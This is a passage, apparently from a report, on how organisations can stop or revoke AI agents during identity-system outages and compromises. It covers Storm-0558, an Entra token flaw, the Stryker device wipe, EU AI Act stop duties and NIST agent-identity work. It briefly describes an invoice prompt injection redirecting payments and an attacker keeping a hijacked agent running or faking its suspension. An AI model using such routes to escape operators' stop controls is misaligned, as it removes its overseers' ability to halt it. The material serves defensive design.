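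The December role failure gives direct evidence for time limits, because roles still ended when their time ran out even though some administrators could not remove them by hand. A fault in the role system can also stop an administrator from disabling an agent while the directory is healthy, if the administrator has to activate a role first. Microsoft reported that some requests succeeded on a retry.

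The February failure is the most relevant to agents, because Microsoft recommends managed identities as credentials for agent blueprints. An agent in one of the two regions might have been unable to get a token even though nothing was wrong with its own record. Microsoft's Copilot Studio was among the affected services.

An agent may also stop because a safety filter on its model fails. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter used by all of Google's Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reports that callers received overload errors for just under two hours. An operator who saw only that the agents had stopped might wrongly suspect the identity system.

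### When every client retries at once

Repairing the original fault doesn't always end the outage. When copies of Google's Service Control restarted, they overloaded the database they all had to read. Microsoft twice added capacity to the managed identity service, and retries overwhelmed it each time. The service recovered only after engineers removed all the traffic and let it back gradually.

An Amazon management system holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes. Many of these leases expired during the DynamoDB outage, though virtual machines that were already running kept working. When the database returned at 2:25 a.m., the system had to establish so many leases that some attempts timed out before they finished, and it had to start them again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which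 took until 5:28 a.m.

The three-hour outage in the earlier calculation could therefore last much longer for agents that need new tokens. Shorter token lifetimes make the delay worse because more tokens will have expired by the time the provider returns. Operators can reduce the risk by making agents wait longer after each failed attempt and adding a random delay, so that they don't all retry together. Google's report lists this among its remedies.

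### Stored decisions and backup sign-in

A gateway can keep working through an outage by storing recent decisions. A later edition of Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an example from networking, in which a surge of updates on 30 September 2026 overwhelmed the service that supplies settings to network gateways. Some gateways restarted, couldn't get their settings, and lost the connection to customers' own networks. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they switched to locally stored copies of the last settings known to work. They had restored their connections by 22:36, more than three and a half hours before the central service fully recovered.

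Stored information becomes less reliable as conditions change. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* describes how Google's network lost contact with its control system and failed open, at first without affecting customers. Then the network's layout changed, traffic took poor routes, and congestion followed. For an agent, the change might be a revocation. A stored permission should therefore have its own expiry time, while a stored refusal should last until the gateway receives a valid instruction to lift it.

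Microsoft runs a backup authentication system for Entra. It keeps information from earlier sign-ins and can issue new tokens for existing sessions when the main service fails. Some of that information, such as which groups a person belongs to, may be out of date. For each access rule, administrators can choose whether the backup may use the older information or must refuse access.

Since April 2025, Microsoft has included sign-ins that succeed through the backup in Entra's availability figures. This raised that month's figure from 99.998% to 99.999%, which suggests that the backup completed roughly half of the sign-ins that would otherwise have counted as failures. The figures are rounded averages, so they don't show how well the backup would protect a particular company's agents. The operator should ask whether the backup covers agent identities, and how soon it receives the update when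 an agent is disabled. If it works from old records, it could renew a revoked agent's access. A second system that can issue tokens also gives attackers another target.

### Emergency accounts and local stop controls

An emergency account lets an administrator sign in without the usual identity provider. In January 2026, customers had trouble signing in to Splunk's monitoring service through Entra. Splunk's *SSO Authentication Issues with Azure Entra ID* (2026) recommended signing in to a local administrator account with an email address and password, then using it to let other staff back in.

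An emergency account has to be independent of whatever has failed. During Amazon's outage, some customers signing in outside Northern Virginia got errors even with the root credential, the most powerful one for an Amazon account. A second sign-in step can add another dependency. RSA (2026), which provides authentication services, had a fault in January that affected European customers, and it reversed that month's software release. An Entra emergency account can't disable an agent if Entra can't accept the change.

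These accounts are dangerous because they bypass normal checks. The company should store their credentials offline, test the accounts regularly, and raise an alert whenever anyone uses one. At least two people need to know how to get the credentials. Otherwise, if the only person who knows is away during an outage, nobody may be able to sign in.

Local stop controls work without the console. Each gateway could keep a short list of blocked agents and check it before looking at the token. Staff on call could add ap-agent-02 to the list at 10:30, and its next payment would fail even though its token was valid until 11:00. The control should only be able to block agents, so that an attacker who gained access to it could interrupt work but not grant new permissions. With eight gateways, staff would have to update eight lists and reconcile them with the console afterwards.

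The operator could also stop the agent's server, but this may depend on the same cloud provider. Amazon reported about 14 hours of increased errors in the interface for managing virtual machines. A local command on the machine or a block at the company's own firewall might still work. For the accounts-payable agent, the last resort is to phone the bank and have it freeze the account the agent pays from, which also stops everyone else's payments from that account.

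### Different rules for reading and paying

A company doesn't have to choose one answer for everything an agent does. It can compare the expected losses for each type of request. Failing open is cheaper when:

chance that the agent should be stopped × loss if it continues < cost of stopping it

Suppose a three-hour stoppage costs the company €2,000 in overtime and late fees. At the earlier rate of €5,000 every two seconds, an hour of unwanted payments costs €9 million. Failing open then makes sense only if the chance of needing to stop the agent during the outage is below about 0.02%. With a daily limit of €50,000, the threshold rises to 4%, but the payments service would have to enforce that limit without relying on the identity system. The agent is more likely to need stopping if someone caused the outage deliberately to keep a hijacked agent running.

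The company might set these defaults:

| Request | When the gateway loses contact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Allow for up to four hours | The agent can prepare payments for later |
| Pay a listed supplier up to €500 | Allow for 15 minutes, then hold | Short outages cause no delay, and losses stay small |
| Make a larger payment | Hold | The company may not get the money back |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Refuse | One false change can misdirect many payments |
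| Block an agent | Accept from staff on call | A mistaken block is easy to reverse |

To allow four hours of reading with one-hour tokens, the gateway would have to accept tokens that had expired during the outage. It should do this only for agents it already had on record, and only for the mailbox. A revoked agent could still read and copy confidential invoices, so the personnel department might choose to block its expenses agent from both reading and paying.

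Held payments need a new decision when the provider comes back online. If the gateway released them without one at 13:20, it could carry out instructions from an agent that the operator had tried to disable at 10:30. Clerks may also have paid some urgent invoices through the bank's website during the outage, so the company has to compare the held payments with the bank's records before releasing any.

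## What happens when the identity system or console is compromised?

If an intruder takes over the identity system, the company's gateways keep receiving instructions that look genuine, but some of them are false. Failing closed doesn't help, because the gateways are still in contact with the identity system. It would block requests only if the gateways lost that contact and stopped receiving instructions, as they do during an outage.

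An attacker who controls the identity provider can issue a token in the accounts-payable agent's name even if the agent isn't running. They can re-enable an agent that the operator disabled at 10:10, or register a new one with permission to change suppliers' bank details. They can also disable every legitimate agent at once. If they control the console too, they can make it show ap-agent-02 as suspended while the agent keeps making payments.

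Centralisation can reduce a company's average losses and still make its worst year much worse. Suppose a company has 200 agents, each with its own key in a settings file, and each key has a 2 percent chance of theft in a year. The company should expect to lose control of four agents a year, usually one at a time. If it moves them all to a central identity system with a 0.5 percent chance of compromise in a year, the average falls to one agent a year, but the company loses none in most years and all 200 at once in an occasional year. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

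The control authority can fail in four ways, and each needs a different response:

| Failure | What happens | Does disabling the agent help? | What ends the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen signing key | An outsider makes tokens that pass the signature check | Not at gateways that check only the token | Every service stops accepting the key |
| Flaw in the identity system | The system accepts credentials that it should refuse | Often not | The vendor fixes the flaw |
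| Captured administrator account | An intruder gives orders through the real console | Only until the intruder re-enables the agent | The operator removes the intruder and every account they created |
| Mistaken order | A rightful administrator stops the wrong agents, or too many | No, because the order disabled agents that should be running | An administrator reverses the order |

### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

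In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email belonging to 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, links the group to the Chinese government in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

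The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Anyone with a copy of such a key can make tokens without contacting the identity provider. This key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens made it work for organisations' email too. This gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

The State Department discovered the intrusion through a log of access to individual emails, which Microsoft offered only to customers with a premium licence. The department had written its own alert rule for the log, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to detect unusual programs reading mail. The rule raised several alerts on 16 June. It had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

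Few of the other victims, if any, had this log. The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft then turned on the better logging for Commerce, but couldn't supply earlier records because it had never collected them. British investigators had the same problem when they tried to verify what Microsoft told them. A licence alone might not have helped, since the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this very large log in detail.

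Microsoft never issued these tokens, so a sign-in log could not have shown it issuing them. The mail service's log was useful because the group had to go through that service to get the emails. US government investigators re-created most of the group's method and concluded that the group could not have used it without leaving entries in that log.

The State Department could detect the intrusion but couldn't stop it. It had confirmed by 19 June that intruders were reading its mail, yet they got into six more of its accounts between 21 and 24 June. Changing passwords wouldn't have stopped them because they had a key that let them make a token for any user, and only Microsoft could revoke that key. Microsoft first suspected stolen credentials or compromised devices, and on its advice British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices.

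In the Board's timeline, Microsoft withdrew the key on 24 June, although it discovered the forged tokens on about 26 June. By 3 July, Microsoft had also cleared stored data connected with the key, fixed the flaw and replaced other signing keys. Withdrawing the key made the group easier to track, because Microsoft's systems no longer used it and any further attempt to use it came from the intruders.

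Besides State's alert rule, investigators had help from outside Microsoft's systems. The group had rented a server from a US company, and the government used a legal order to get a copy of the server's disk.

By March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023, it had published a post saying the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file containing the key, but took six months to correct the post. The Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to signing keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

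### CVE-2025-55241: a flaw in Entra

A flaw in the identity system can give an outsider an administrator's powers without any theft of credentials. *One Token to rule them all* (2025) describes a flaw that its author, Dirk-jan Mollema, found in Entra in July 2025. Microsoft's services used internal credentials called Actor tokens to act for users when contacting one another. An older interface to the directory did not properly check which tenant these tokens came from. Mollema could therefore have used a token from his own test tenant to act as any user in almost any other organisation's tenant, including its most powerful administrators.

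The victims would have seen little evidence of the intrusion. Microsoft did not log the issuing of Actor tokens, and the older interface did not log requests to read the directory, so an intruder could have copied a company's access rules and list of applications without leaving a record. Changes usually produced a log entry, but it named the administrator the intruder was impersonating. If the intruder had re-enabled ap-agent-02, that administrator would wrongly have appeared responsible.

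Mollema did find one clue. The entries combined an administrator's account name with the display name of a Microsoft product, such as Exchange. He published a search for this mismatch, which administrators can run on any old logs they still have.

Nobody could revoke an Actor token during its 24-hour life, and a tenant's access rules did not apply to it. An administrator who noticed an unwanted change could have reversed it, but the intruder could have made it again.

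An outside researcher found the problem, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days after his report. Microsoft found no abuse in its records, but that is reassuring only if the records would have shown it, and customers can't check who read their directories. When Microsoft published the flaw in September 2025, it told customers they didn't need to do anything. SecurityWeek warned that this practice could give people a false sense of security about a vendor.

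Microsoft also runs separate national clouds, which have their own signing keys. Mollema thinks an intruder probably could not have used the flaw to cross from the ordinary cloud into a national one, but he had no access to test this.

### The attack on Stryker

On 11 March 2026, attackers erased tens of thousands of computers at Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they used Intune, the Microsoft service through which Stryker managed its devices. Administrators normally use Intune's wipe command to erase a lost laptop, for example. A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued an alert urging other organisations to protect themselves against similar misuse of legitimate device-management software. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to the alert.

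It is less certain how the attackers got control of Intune. Fixed Intel reproduces a report by the news site BleepingComputer, whose unnamed source said the attackers captured an administrator account and created a second one with full powers. The source also said they wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. Healthcare Dive reports that Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, gave a figure of 40,000 laptops. Both figures could be right if the other devices were mainly phones. SOCRadar, a security company, cautions that Stryker has not confirmed the full sequence of events.

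Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) initially reported no sign of malware in the attack, but investigators later found a malicious file that the attackers had used to run commands and hide their activity. Stryker also wrote that its teams had worked to remove the intruder and "regain access", which suggests that it had lost control of at least some systems.

Systems outside the affected Microsoft environment limited the damage. Stryker's products on Amazon's and Google's clouds kept running, as did hospital equipment that didn't rely on the company's internal network. Sales staff took some orders by hand. But Stryker did not restore its operations until the first week of April, and delivery delays forced hospitals to reschedule some procedures that used custom-made implants. An analyst estimated that its quarterly sales were about $317 million below market expectations.

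These sources don't describe any AI agents in the attack. But a company might use the same kind of console to stop an agent on a laptop in an emergency, and an intruder who gained access to the console could misuse that power. The lasting harm depends on what the console can do. If an intruder disables 200 agents, the operator can re-enable them, but erased laptops have to be set up again.

### Apple and Facebook's certificate

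A legitimate order can also stop too much. In January 2019, TechCrunch reported that Facebook was paying people, including teenagers, to install an app that collected data about how they used their phones. Facebook had distributed the app with an enterprise certificate, which lets a company install its own software on employees' iPhones without going through the App Store. Apple's terms restricted the certificate to internal use, so Apple revoked it.

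Facebook had signed its other internal iPhone apps with the same certificate. Test versions of Facebook and Instagram stopped opening, as did the apps employees used for company transport and lunch menus. Facebook could see what was wrong, but only Apple could restore the certificate, which it did about a day later. Apps from the public App Store still worked because they didn't depend on the certificate.

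Apple revoked the certificate deliberately, but the effect on employees who had nothing to do with the research app was the same as if it had done so by accident. An administrator could do something similar by disabling a blueprint when only the French subsidiary's agent is at fault. If Facebook had used a separate certificate for the research app, Apple could have revoked only that one, although it might still have chosen to revoke both.

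### What each safeguard leaves open

No single safeguard covers all four failures:

| Safeguard | Stolen key | Flaw in the identity system | Captured administrator | Mistaken order | Cost in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in special hardware | Makes copying much harder | No help | Stops them copying the key | No help | Staff may have to attend in person to replace a key |
| Key rotation | Limits how long a copy works | No help | No help | No help | Early rotation forces every agent to get a new token |
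| Approval by two people | No help | Little help | Helps unless the intruder controls both accounts | Helps if the second person checks | The wait for the second person |
| Limits on bulk actions | No help | Helps only if the flaw doesn't bypass them | Slows the intruder | Limits the damage | Delays a justified mass stop |
| Separate logs | Can reveal forged tokens | Helps only if the system records the activity | Preserves evidence | Shows what to reverse | No delay |
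| Recovery accounts | No help | Little help | Can restore the operator's access | Can reverse the order | Time to get the credentials |
| Separate issuers | Limits what the key opens | Helps if the other issuer lacks the flaw | Limits the intruder's reach | Limits the damage if each issuer has its own agents | More consoles to use |

### Protecting the signing key

A hardware security module is a device that stores a signing key and uses it without revealing it. The identity provider's software sends the device a token and receives a signature. An intruder who controls that software can request signatures until the operator shuts them out, whereas a copied key would keep working afterwards. The Board accepts that these devices may not be practical at every scale, but recommends at least keeping keys in isolated systems.

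Microsoft had planned to retire its 2016 key in March 2021. But it stopped rotating its consumer keys (regularly replacing them with new ones) that year because of a major outage linked to the manual process, and it had no alarm for old keys. The Board recommends automatic rotation, for example every month. With monthly rotation, a key copied at a random time would work for about two more weeks on average, if every service promptly stopped accepting old keys. Rotation doesn't help much if the thief can return for the next key.

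Automatic key rotation can also cause outages, as it did for Microsoft's resource gateway in December 2025. But a company that replaces its keys every month has practised what it must do if one is stolen. If it withdraws a key early, all 200 agents need new tokens at once and may overload the identity provider.

The Board also recommends recording every token when it is issued and checking that record when someone uses the token. Google has redesigned its identity system to do this as much as possible. A forged token can have a valid signature but won't have a record, so the service would refuse it. The Board says that outside services relying on a cloud provider's identity system can't use this method. That seems too broad, because outside services can do a similar check through introspection if the provider supports it.

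None of these measures would have stopped someone from exploiting Mollema's flaw, because Entra had itself issued and signed the Actor token.

### Approval and limits in the console

CISA recommends requiring a second administrator account to approve device wipes, role changes and other high-impact actions in Intune. This might have prevented the mass wipe at Stryker, but one person could control both accounts. If the attackers did create another administrator account, they might have used it to approve their own requests. The company therefore also needs two people to approve new administrators and approvers, including those created in Entra rather than Intune.

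If disabling an agent requires a second person's approval and that person responds after ten minutes, an agent that pays €5,000 every two seconds can make another 300 payments, worth €1.5 million. One person should therefore be able to disable a single agent alone. The company can still require two people to re-enable an agent, create an administrator, delete records or stop many agents at once.

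An intruder with one captured account could still disable agents one by one, so the company also needs an hourly limit on disabling agents. A similar limit of 50 device wipes an hour would have limited the Stryker attackers to 150 devices in three hours. The limit has to cover the whole company rather than each account, because an intruder could otherwise get around it by creating more accounts. No single administrator should be able to raise it, but two people should be able to override it if a faulty update affects every agent.

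A second person will catch a mistake only if they can see what the order would do. An order to disable the accounts-payable blueprint may look routine. If the approval screen lists the agents it would stop in all three subsidiaries, the approver is more likely to ask why a problem in the French subsidiary requires stopping agents in the other two.

Someone with a stolen signing key doesn't need the console, so these controls don't affect them. The payments service's own daily limit still applies to them, because the service can count payments whether or not the token is genuine.

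### Records and controls that an intruder cannot change

The company can look for forged tokens by comparing the gateway's log with the identity provider's. In the Corvey case, token 7f3a91 appeared in both. If the gateway's log contains a token that the identity provider has no record of issuing, someone may have forged it. A careful forger could copy the number of a genuine token, so the company should also compare the agent, the time and the permissions. The comparison works only if the provider logs every token it issues, which Microsoft did not do for Actor tokens.

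Both logs should go to a store run by a separate party, where the identity system's administrators can't edit or delete them. An intruder who takes over the console may be able to stop new records from arriving, but can't change the old ones. The store should raise an alert if records stop arriving, and it must keep them long enough to show when an intrusion began. Microsoft published 15 May as the start of the Storm-0558 intrusion, but it may have begun earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days. The Board recommends that cloud providers keep logs of all access to customers' business data for at least six months and supply them at no extra charge.

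An emergency account may let the operator back in after an intruder locks out the other administrators. But an intruder with full powers can disable the emergency account too if it is in the same Entra tenant. A gateway's local list of blocked agents would still work, as long as staff can sign in to the gateway without Entra.

Blocking one agent isn't enough if an intruder has the signing key, because the intruder can make a token in another agent's name. The gateway then has to reject every token signed with that key. Staff should know how to do this without the identity provider, and should expect it to stop every agent that relies on the key.

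### Dividing authority between issuers

A company can give its finance agents one identity provider and its personnel agents another. A compromise of the finance provider would then leave the personnel agents working, much as Stryker's products on other clouds survived the attack on its Microsoft environment. Separate keys can have a similar effect within one provider. Oracle's cloud, for example, requires each customer to have its own key pair for signing requests. However, with two providers, an operator who needs to stop every agent has to use two consoles and may forget one under pressure.

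The payments service could also require tokens from two issuers before it pays anyone. An intruder who controls only one issuer can't make payments, and the operator can stop the agent by having the service refuse either issuer's token. But an outage or a mistaken order at either issuer also stops the agent. If each issuer is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, or about 9 hours a year, and their outages are unrelated, the agent can't make payments for about 17.5 hours a year.

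The company could accept this for changes to suppliers' bank details, which are rare and can usually wait, and use one issuer for small payments. The two issuers need different administrators, signing keys and software. If one person's account can administer both, an intruder who takes over that account can still approve a change to bank details.

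## Who may revoke an agent, and who must be able to?

So far the company has run the accounts-payable agent only for itself. Suppose it now sells the service to a chain of bakeries. The agent runs on a cloud provider's server, uses a model from a separate AI company, and pays the bakeries' suppliers from the bakeries' own account at the payments service. Each of the five parties can stop part of this work:

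| Party | What it can withdraw | What it can see | What continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakeries (customer and account holder) | Their permission for the agent to use their account | Payments from their account | The agent's work for other customers |
| Company (operator) | The agent's identity, its new tokens and its running process | The agent's traces and the company's own logs | Tokens that services still accept, and payments already under way |
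| Cloud provider | The server and its network connection | Resource use and connections, but normally not encrypted content | Copied tokens, and the sub-agent at another provider |
| Model provider | Access to the model | The text going to and from the model | The runtime, which can finish queued jobs or switch to another model |
| Payments service | Its acceptance of the agent's requests | The requests it receives | Email and every other service the agent uses |

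Contracts and technical choices change these powers. For example, if the bakeries gave the agent their password, they may have to change it to revoke the agent's access.

The party that notices a problem often can't deal with it alone. The bakeries may spot a payment to the wrong supplier, but the company has the trace that would explain it. The bakeries can protect their own money by withdrawing their permission at the payments service, but this doesn't protect the company's other customers, whose payments may go wrong for the same reason. The company can protect them too by stopping the agent for everybody.

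More than 400 people took part in NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to many connected services, and that credential revocation needs more attention. Participants also wanted contracts to cover vendors' responsibilities and incident reporting. They warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The bakeries' contract should therefore specify whom to call at night and how soon that person must stop the agent.

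### Binding rules

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains the most explicit duties to keep an AI system stoppable, but they apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that pays invoices probably isn't one. If the company also sold the bakeries an agent for ranking applicants, the company would be the provider, which develops the system, and the bakeries would probably be the deployer, which uses it. Their main duties would be:

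| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | People can oversee the system, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent people with enough authority oversee the system; the deployer monitors it, keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspends use if the system may present a risk |

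A deployer that suspends a system for this reason must also inform the provider and the authorities. So the bakeries must be able to stop using the agent themselves, without waiting for the company to agree that something is wrong.

Under the "safe state" wording in Article 14, a button that only kills an agent's process might not be enough, because it can leave work half done. The Act sets no maximum time for a stop to take effect, and these articles don't require each agent to have its own identity. The duty to keep logs also has a gap, because the bakeries don't control the records at the cloud and model providers.

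None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most systems, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 50 separately requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require the system to identify which agent it is or who runs it.

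Since 2018, a stricter EU rule has required investment firms that use algorithmic trading to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. They must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The rule covers an AI agent that trades for such a firm because it applies to the activity, whatever software is used. It also covers work already in progress, which an ordinary console may not stop.

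General law may require a stop control even where no rule mentions one. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent without measures to limit its authority and revoke it. Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm, and published incidents have made unauthorised actions by agents foreseeable. Blycha and colleagues also cite a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The decision supports holding a company responsible for its software, but the tribunal did not decide what controls the software needs.

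### Official advice

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit each agent's access to tools and data, give each agent an identity traceable to someone responsible, and decide in advance which actions need human approval. It also recommends preparing to take a malfunctioning agent offline. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

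The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have also issued voluntary advice. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks. The agencies advise organisations to shut down undesired activity and to verify containment before letting an agent resume work. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that organisations should build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly.

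The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody directed and that break the operator's limits. According to the National Law Review, actions that result from a prompt injection don't count, because an attacker directed them. If hidden text in an invoice led an agent to redirect a payment, that would be an ordinary security incident under this definition, but the company would still need the same stop control.

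Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the advice leaves victims dangerously exposed. The recommended practices include coordinating with affected parties, but they are voluntary, so a victim can't compel an operator to follow them.

### The NIST project on agent identity

NIST also has a project on managing agents through identity systems. Booth and colleagues opened it with a concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. They ask what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should stay fixed or change with the task, and how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action. They also ask how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict what it will need.

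Revocation comes up in a question about managing agents' keys and in the paper's list of standards. The list includes SCIM, a common format for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems. If the bakeries' services supported SCIM, disabling the agent in one directory could disable its accounts at all of them. But none of the questions is about who should have the right to revoke an agent that several companies help to run.

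The paper drew more than 600 responses. One of them, SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), recommends that the organisation that owns an agent manage and revoke the agent's keys centrally, under human oversight. SpruceID, which makes identity software, would give each agent a lasting identity and separate, temporary permissions, so that the organisation could withdraw one permission without disabling the identity.

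In responses to a separate NIST request about agent security, Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others also asked for agents to have verifiable credentials that operators can revoke at machine speed, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Several of these companies sell identity or security products, so they would benefit from such a requirement.

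Atsign, another vendor, argues in a comment under NIST's August blog post that revocation must also reach data already delivered to an agent, and claims that its product does this. That may be possible while the data stays inside a system the owner controls, but not once the agent has emailed it to someone else.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., October 2026) sets out ten principles. Responses to the concept paper helped shape them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should be traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

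The project is still at an early stage. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments" on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It has released a summary of the responses and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk, still described the demonstration as planned. The final product will be a voluntary practice guide with example systems that NIST builds in its laboratory from commercial products.

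### Central directories or decentralised identifiers?

A central directory lets an administrator revoke an agent by changing one record, but this works less well between organisations. For example, a payments service may not want to rely on the directory of a company whose agents use it, and the company may not want to put its agents in the service's directory.

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) work without a common directory. Someone creates a pair of keys, derives the identifier from the public key, and proves control of it with the private key. The identifier points to a document that contains the public key. Organisations can then issue signed credentials to the identifier's holder, such as "this agent may pay invoices for the bakeries". A shared registry, often a blockchain, can record which credentials the issuers have revoked.

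Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that central identifiers require a registrar that everyone trusts. They think this is a poor fit for agents, because people can copy and retire agents at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another. Their proposal adds three things to the decentralised identifier (DID): a fingerprint of the agent's model, a check of its behaviour over time, and a time-limited delegation from a responsible person. The first two should help a service detect when somebody has secretly swapped the model. If the service instead relies on an outside authority to vouch for the model, an attacker who takes over that authority can vouch for the swapped one.

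Whoever holds the private key of a decentralised identifier (DID) controls it. If only the agent's runtime has the key, the company can't retire the identifier from its console. It can still revoke the credentials it issued, but this works only with services that check the registry. Blocking the identifier achieves little by itself if an attacker can register new DIDs at negligible cost, as Ramil and colleagues assume. In that case, a payments service that wants to keep a blocked agent out has to require a credential from an organisation it recognises, which brings back some of the central trust that DIDs were meant to avoid.

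SpruceID's proposal combines the two approaches by using DIDs to identify agents across organisations while leaving each owner in charge of its agents' keys. That seems better for the company, whose directory can already disable its agents quickly. Credentials that other organisations can verify would be useful for the bakeries and the payments service. A fully decentralised system makes more sense in an open market where the participants have no existing relationship, but revocation there depends on services checking whether credentials have been revoked, and nobody can order them to do so.

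### The account holder's agent and the platform's rules

The bakeries could appoint an employee to make payments from their account. It is less clear whether they may appoint an AI agent if the payments service objects. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a right for account holders to let software use the privileges they already have. The account holder must be able to revoke the software's access. The software can't do anything the account holder couldn't do, and it doesn't become the owner of the account.

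Platforms have good reasons to want a veto. Agents can overload a service, expose other people's data, and make fraud harder to detect because their behaviour differs from a person's. But a platform can use its veto to protect its own business, for example by banning outside agents while selling its own.

Zhang and Xu use an economic model to study how the veto affects investment. Suppose the agent would save the bakeries €10,000, and it would cost them and the company €6,000 to adapt it to the payments service. Together they would gain €4,000. Once they have spent the money, however, the payments service can threaten to block the agent unless it gets half of the savings. The bakeries and the company would be left with €5,000, which is less than they spent. If they expect this, they won't build the agent at all. Economists call this a hold-up problem. (The figures are illustrative and simplify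 the model, which also includes the platform's own investment.)

Giving account holders an unconditional right removes much of this threat but weakens the incentive to make agents safe. If a faulty agent slows the service for everyone, the company suffers only part of the harm, so it may spend too little on preventing the fault.

The paper's third option is certified delegation. The platform can't refuse an agent merely because it is software if the agent meets requirements such as clear authorization, revocability, records for auditors, and limits on how often it sends requests. It can still refuse an agent that fails them. Zhang and Xu's model favours the account holder where the agent creates most of the value, and the platform where security or other people's privacy matters most.

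The simulations show that certification can reduce losses under the chosen parameter values, but they don't estimate its effects in any real dispute. The result also depends on the certifier being competent and independent. If the largest platforms wrote the requirements, they could exclude competitors by making certification expensive.

The right to dismiss an agent is easier to defend than the right to appoint one. Under the paper's definition, software that ignores a revocation loses its protection, so the platform can block it. The bakeries should therefore be able to end the agent's access at the payments service without the company's consent. An account holder shouldn't have to give a reason for dismissing an agent, though a platform should have to give one for refusing an agent.

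### Public identifiers and privacy

Outsiders, such as the owner of a website that an agent has damaged, could use a public identifier to find out whom to contact. In their paper on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to the legal identities of people or companies for this kind of accountability.

The same identifier would let services combine their records. If the bakeries' agent used one identifier with its bank, its flour supplier and a property website, those businesses could work out that the bakeries were short of cash and planning to close a shop. For an agent that acts for an individual, the combined records might include medical appointments and political donations.

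Pairwise identifiers reduce this risk by giving the agent a different identifier for each service, while the issuer keeps a private record of which ones belong together. A court or regulator could require the issuer to disclose that record after an incident. Pairwise identifiers also make revocation more complicated, because the issuer has to cancel every identifier, and a service that blocks one can't tell other services which agent to look out for.

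Checking for revocation can also reveal information. If the payments service asks the issuer about the agent's credential before each payment, the issuer learns when the bakeries pay their bills. SpruceID recommends status lists, which avoid this:

1. The issuer gives each credential a position on a long list.
2. It publishes the whole list, with a 0 for each valid credential and a 1 for each revoked one.
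3. The payments service downloads the list and looks up the agent's position itself.

In the version from the web standards body W3C, a list has at least 131,072 positions, so downloading it reveals little about which credential the service wants to check. However, a revoked agent keeps its access until the service next downloads the list. The payments service could reasonably query the issuer directly for large payments and use the list for the rest.

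### When a model provider cuts off a customer

A model provider can stop every agent that depends on its models, including agents whose operators are absent, careless or malicious. It may also see a pattern of misuse across many customers that no single customer could see. If it had to hold a hearing before acting, an attack could be over before the hearing began.

But if the provider is wrong, the company loses its agents for all its customers at once, and perhaps has nobody to appeal to. A provider may also cut off access for commercial reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, had to its Claude models. Windsurf said it got less than five days' notice. According to TechCrunch, an Anthropic co-founder explained the decision by citing reports that OpenAI, a competitor, was about to buy Windsurf, and said it would be odd to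 sell Claude to OpenAI.

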